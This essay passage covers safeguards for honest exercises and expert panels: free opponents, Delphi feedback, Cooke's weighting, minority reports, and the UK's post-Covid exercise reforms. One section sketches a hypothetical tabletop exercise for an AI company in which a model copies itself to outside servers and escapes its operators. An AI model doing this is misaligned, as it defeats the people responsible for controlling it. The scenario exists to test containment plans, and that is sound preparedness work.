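An exercise can't reveal that a plan fails unless the opponent is free to win. Downes-Martin and colleagues include this in their advice, but another of their recommendations could undermine it. They want directors to deal with "unintended negative lessons" so that participants don't take them away. They probably mean false lessons, such as one caused by a software fault, but a sponsor could easily apply the phrase to a true lesson he dislikes.

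Leaving Red free to win can disrupt training, as Kernan found when Red sank his fleet with thousands of troops waiting to train. The director can plan for this by agreeing beforehand that an early defeat will end the test and the remaining time will go to training.

### What to ask of a panel

Rowe and Wright recommend showing panellists the group's average together with everyone's reasons. The main evidence is their own experiment, in which people who saw reasons made fewer but better changes to their answers. They also cite an earlier study by Best with a similar result. They tentatively advise asking everyone for reasons, not just the panellists at the extremes, because two people can reach the same figure for different reasons. Giving reasons takes panellists longer, and an eloquent writer may gain undue influence.

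Panellists could also share reasons by talking, but this hasn't proved clearly better than Delphi. Rowe and Wright list six comparisons between Delphi and a method that adds discussion before private final estimates. The method with discussion did better in two, worse in one, and not notably differently in three.

A convener should also publish the first-round answers and those of everyone who left, so that outsiders can work out how much of the final figure came from feedback and drop-out. This isn't meant to improve a panel's judgement, and no experiment shows that it does. Publishing these answers puts anonymity at risk. If only nine panellists work for leading AI companies, a table of answers by employer and specialism might identify some of them, so the convener may need to merge small groups.

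Organisers should choose the formula for the final figure before the answers arrive. Rowe and Wright suggest a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out extreme values. For estimates of 1, 2, 5, 20 and 40%, dropping the top and bottom answers gives a mean of 9%, compared with 13.6% for all five. Trimming is sensible when extreme answers are probably mistakes, but on AI risk it may remove the disagreement the panel was supposed to examine.

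### Cooke's method

Rowe and Wright advise giving every expert equal weight. The main alternative, which the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), is to test the experts and give more weight to those who do well.

Analysts ask each expert perhaps ten to twenty questions whose answers the analysts know, or will soon know, but the expert doesn't. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the low figure, a 5% chance that it is above the high figure, and an equal chance that it is above or below the middle figure. Over twenty questions, about two true answers should therefore fall outside the expert's ranges.

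An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose an expert answers 20 questions. If one true answer falls below the expert's range, one falls above it, and the other 18 split evenly above and below the expert's middle estimates, the score is 1. If three fall outside on each side and the rest split evenly, the score is about 0.10. If six fall outside on each side, it is about one in 700,000. The analysts multiply this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't earn a high weight by giving very wide ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

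Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in early comparisons, but they were graded on the same questions used to set them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, held some questions back for grading and found that the advantage was no longer clear. Colson and Cooke (2017) responded with *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, in which they set the weights on 80% of the test questions from 33 professional studies and graded them on the rest. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration with narrow ranges, though equal weights did better on calibration alone.

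Cooke was judging his own method, but his admission about calibration goes against his interest. The choice of weighting depends on what the sponsor needs. Weighted panels give more precise answers, while equal weights reflect uncertainty somewhat better. For estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, equal weights seem more useful.

AI risk poses a harder problem because good test questions have to resemble the question being studied. Analysts could ask about next month's benchmark scores or the number of security incidents that companies will disclose this year. But in the 2022 forecasting tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Weighting by accuracy would therefore probably leave the estimate about the same while basing it on fewer people.

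The convener can also influence the result by choosing the test questions. In that tournament, the experts beat the superforecasters on AI but not on carbon capture. Testing only knowledge of AI would give more weight to the more worried group, while testing forecasts of how fast new technology spreads might give more weight to the less worried one. People from both groups should approve the questions.

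### After the exercise

A minority report lets people who disagree with the conclusions explain why in their own words. It adds only a few pages, but it is useful only if people read it. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, writing that it saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and it was right. The public version released that month left out this dissent. A minority view therefore belongs in the summary and the press release as well as the full report.

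A promise to publish the results whatever they are keeps a sponsor from withholding unfavourable ones. Registered reports in psychology, which journals accept before anyone knows the findings, come close to a test of this. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96% of ordinary papers reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for their riskier ideas, which would account for some of the gap, but a 96% success rate is still hard to believe.

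Having a rival team repeat the exercise is the most demanding safeguard and the only one that can expose a bias affecting all of a team's work. The two human panels in the malware study that Lorenz and Fritz repeated gave very different answers, even though nobody had chosen them as rivals. Repetition doubles the cost, so it is probably worthwhile only when a large decision depends on the result, but any designer can make it possible by publishing the scenario, rules and briefing.

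### The Covid-19 Inquiry and the British government

In 2016 the British government rehearsed a flu pandemic in a three-day exercise called Cygnus. Its report found that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. Peters reports in *Lloyd*, a news report for a magazine about councils, that the public inquiry into Covid-19 later heard that the lessons were kept secret from local government.

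The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first findings in July 2024, and its *Inquiry Recommendations* cover several of the safeguards above. The inquiry recommends that governments hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. After any civil emergency exercise, they should publish a report within three months and, within six, a plan stating who will do what in response. Red teams from outside government should challenge the plans, and a new independent body, set up by law, should assess the country's readiness. These recommendations are based on the record of what went wrong, not on a comparison with countries that did otherwise.

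The government accepted much of this in a weaker form. Its response in January 2025 promised more red teaming but didn't mention bringing in outsiders, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. In July the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) allowed up to twelve months to publish a report on a major exercise, instead of the three the inquiry had asked for. The government refused to create the independent body and planned expert panels instead, each chaired by someone from outside government. But it also planned a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030.

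The first test was Exercise Pegasus, which was based on a new virus from a fictional island. Its three main days were 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. In January, a minister told the House of Lords that each phase had involved 6,000 professionals, that a fourth phase, on recovery, would follow in the summer, and that the report would appear after that, "this winter" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The inquiry's three months, counted from the last main day, ran out at the end of January.

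In July, the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) also gave winter 2026 as the target, and by early December the report had apparently still not appeared. The government could defend this by counting the exercise as unfinished until the fourth phase was over. It also used early findings in a pandemic strategy published in March. The public can therefore read the government's decisions but not the findings behind them. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether spreading the exercise over separate days made it too easy, as one member of the House of Lords suggested.

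Red teaming has advanced, but mostly inside government. In 2026 the Cabinet Office set up its first dedicated function to red-team an internal assessment of 23 emergency capabilities. After a pilot in December 2025, the expert panels that the UK Resilience Academy was to convene were due to start work in April 2026. Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026) records a question that month about which plans the academy had scrutinised. The minister's reply described the pilot but named no plan. In July the Cabinet Office still described the full programme as yet to come.

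The government has been most willing to adopt safeguards that leave it in control, such as more exercises and internal challenge, and slowest to adopt those that would let outsiders check its work. This isn't necessarily bad faith, because three months is a short time to analyse an exercise of that size, and publishing some findings would help an enemy.

### A one-day exercise for an AI company

Suppose an AI company pays for a one-day exercise on loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. In the scenario, one of the company's models copies itself to outside servers. The company wants to know whether its response plan would contain the model within two simulated days.

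Six weeks before the exercise, the facilitator spends an hour with the executive who commissioned it. She says she wants to test the plan. When the facilitator asks why, she says she would like to tell the board next month that the plan works. The facilitator now knows which conclusion would be comfortable for her. They sign a page agreeing that the exercise will look for ways the plan fails and that the company will revise the plan if the model stays free for the two days, and the company pays in full.

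The facilitator invites eight company staff and twelve outsiders. Some outsiders consider loss of control far-fetched, and others consider the company reckless. She records who declines. On the morning of the exercise, all twenty privately write down the chance that the plan will work and their reasons. Company staff might average 80% and the outsiders 40%.

An independent expert on cyberattacks plays the escaped model and may use any method that the real model could plausibly manage. An adjudicator who didn't write the scenario sets the odds of each move aloud before rolling a die. A note-taker keeps the log, which might include these entries:

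| Time | Change to the game | Who asked, and why | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | The model finds it harder to rent servers abroad | The company's head of security, who says that payment checks would catch it | Its chance of success falls from 50% to 30% |
| 11:05 | The regulator can be reached within an hour | A former official, from experience | The company's chance of getting outside help rises from 30% to 50% |
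| 14:30 | Play skips six simulated hours | The facilitator, because lunch overran | The company loses a chance to check its backups |

The head of security may be right about the payment checks. Because the entry is in the log, a reader can ask for evidence and the company can test the checks the following week.

If the model is beyond recovery by eleven o'clock, the facilitator records that the plan failed and opens the envelopes. After a break, play restarts with the model still inside the company so that the staff can practise the rest of the plan. If the plan succeeds, the executive can tell her board that it survived one attack, but not that the exercise showed it was safe, because a plan that fails half the time has an even chance of surviving a single run.

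At the end, the players estimate the chance of success again, and anyone who dissents from the conclusions writes a page. The facilitator publishes within three months and the company publishes its changes within six, following the inquiry's timetable. The company can ask the facilitator to remove details that would help an attacker, as the stricter agreements with outside evaluators of AI models allow, and she marks each removal. Together, the safeguards add two or three people and a few days of work, so the main downside for the company is the risk of a bad result in public.

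### Whether strict rules keep people away

The main objection is that companies and officials would refuse these terms. Without anyone from an AI company, an exercise on loss of control would lack people who know who can switch off a model and how long that takes. Decision-makers may also not use results they had no part in producing, which is the argument for seeking their buy-in. For this reason, Downes-Martin and colleagues advise keeping a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions without letting those preconceptions drive its design or report, though this is difficult to do.

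There is no good count of how many sponsors have walked away from strict terms. The British government's response suggests that sponsors accept or reject safeguards individually. It kept and enlarged the exercises but resisted quick publication and outside scrutiny. Similarly, Anthropic gave up its veto over some of METR's reports but kept the right to redact.

Participants such as officials lose nothing from most of the safeguards, including an independent adjudicator, sealed predictions and a log of rule changes. People worry about publication, but an organiser can restrict it in steps, first by leaving out who said what, then by removing sensitive details, then by agreeing to a delay with a fixed end date. The organiser should keep the right to publish the result, the log and a list of what was removed. If a sponsor won't allow that, the exercise can still be useful as private training,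 but nobody should cite it as evidence.

Strict terms also affect who agrees to take part. Suppose ten companies are invited to a published exercise, and four of them have plans that would fail. If five of the six well-prepared companies accept but only one of the other four does, the public will see one failure in six, or 17%, when the true rate is 40%. Looser terms might bring in the badly prepared companies, whose plans most need testing, but the public would then learn nothing about them. Publishing the names of companies that declined would help, although a company can have innocent reasons for declining.

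### Separate exercises for analysis and persuasion

Some of the conflict disappears if the sponsor pays for two exercises. The first is a small exercise for analysis, in which the opponent is free to win and the sponsor's staff take part only as players or sources of information. The second is for persuasion or training, and its designers help executives work through the failures found in the first. Executives can reshape the second scenario as much as they like, because nobody will use its outcome to judge whether the plan works.

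If the persuasive exercise comes before the analysis, participants will already have committed themselves to a view, and the sponsor may see no reason to pay for the analysis. Holding the analysis first also gives the facilitator of the persuasive exercise an honest answer when a manager asks why the scenario is so unpleasant.

No one appears to have compared this arrangement with a single mixed exercise, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on Millennium Challenge, where the need to train thousands of troops took priority over the test. Separate exercises cost more, though the first can be cheap. For Millennium Challenge, a dozen people in a room for a day could have found that a swarm of small boats threatened the fleet.

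Running two exercises also lets a sponsor publish the persuasive one and present it as the analysis. The simplest defence is for the signed objectives paper to state which kind of exercise it covers, and for the facilitator to print that paper on the first page of the report. A journalist or regulator can then see at once whether the exercise could have produced an unwelcome result.
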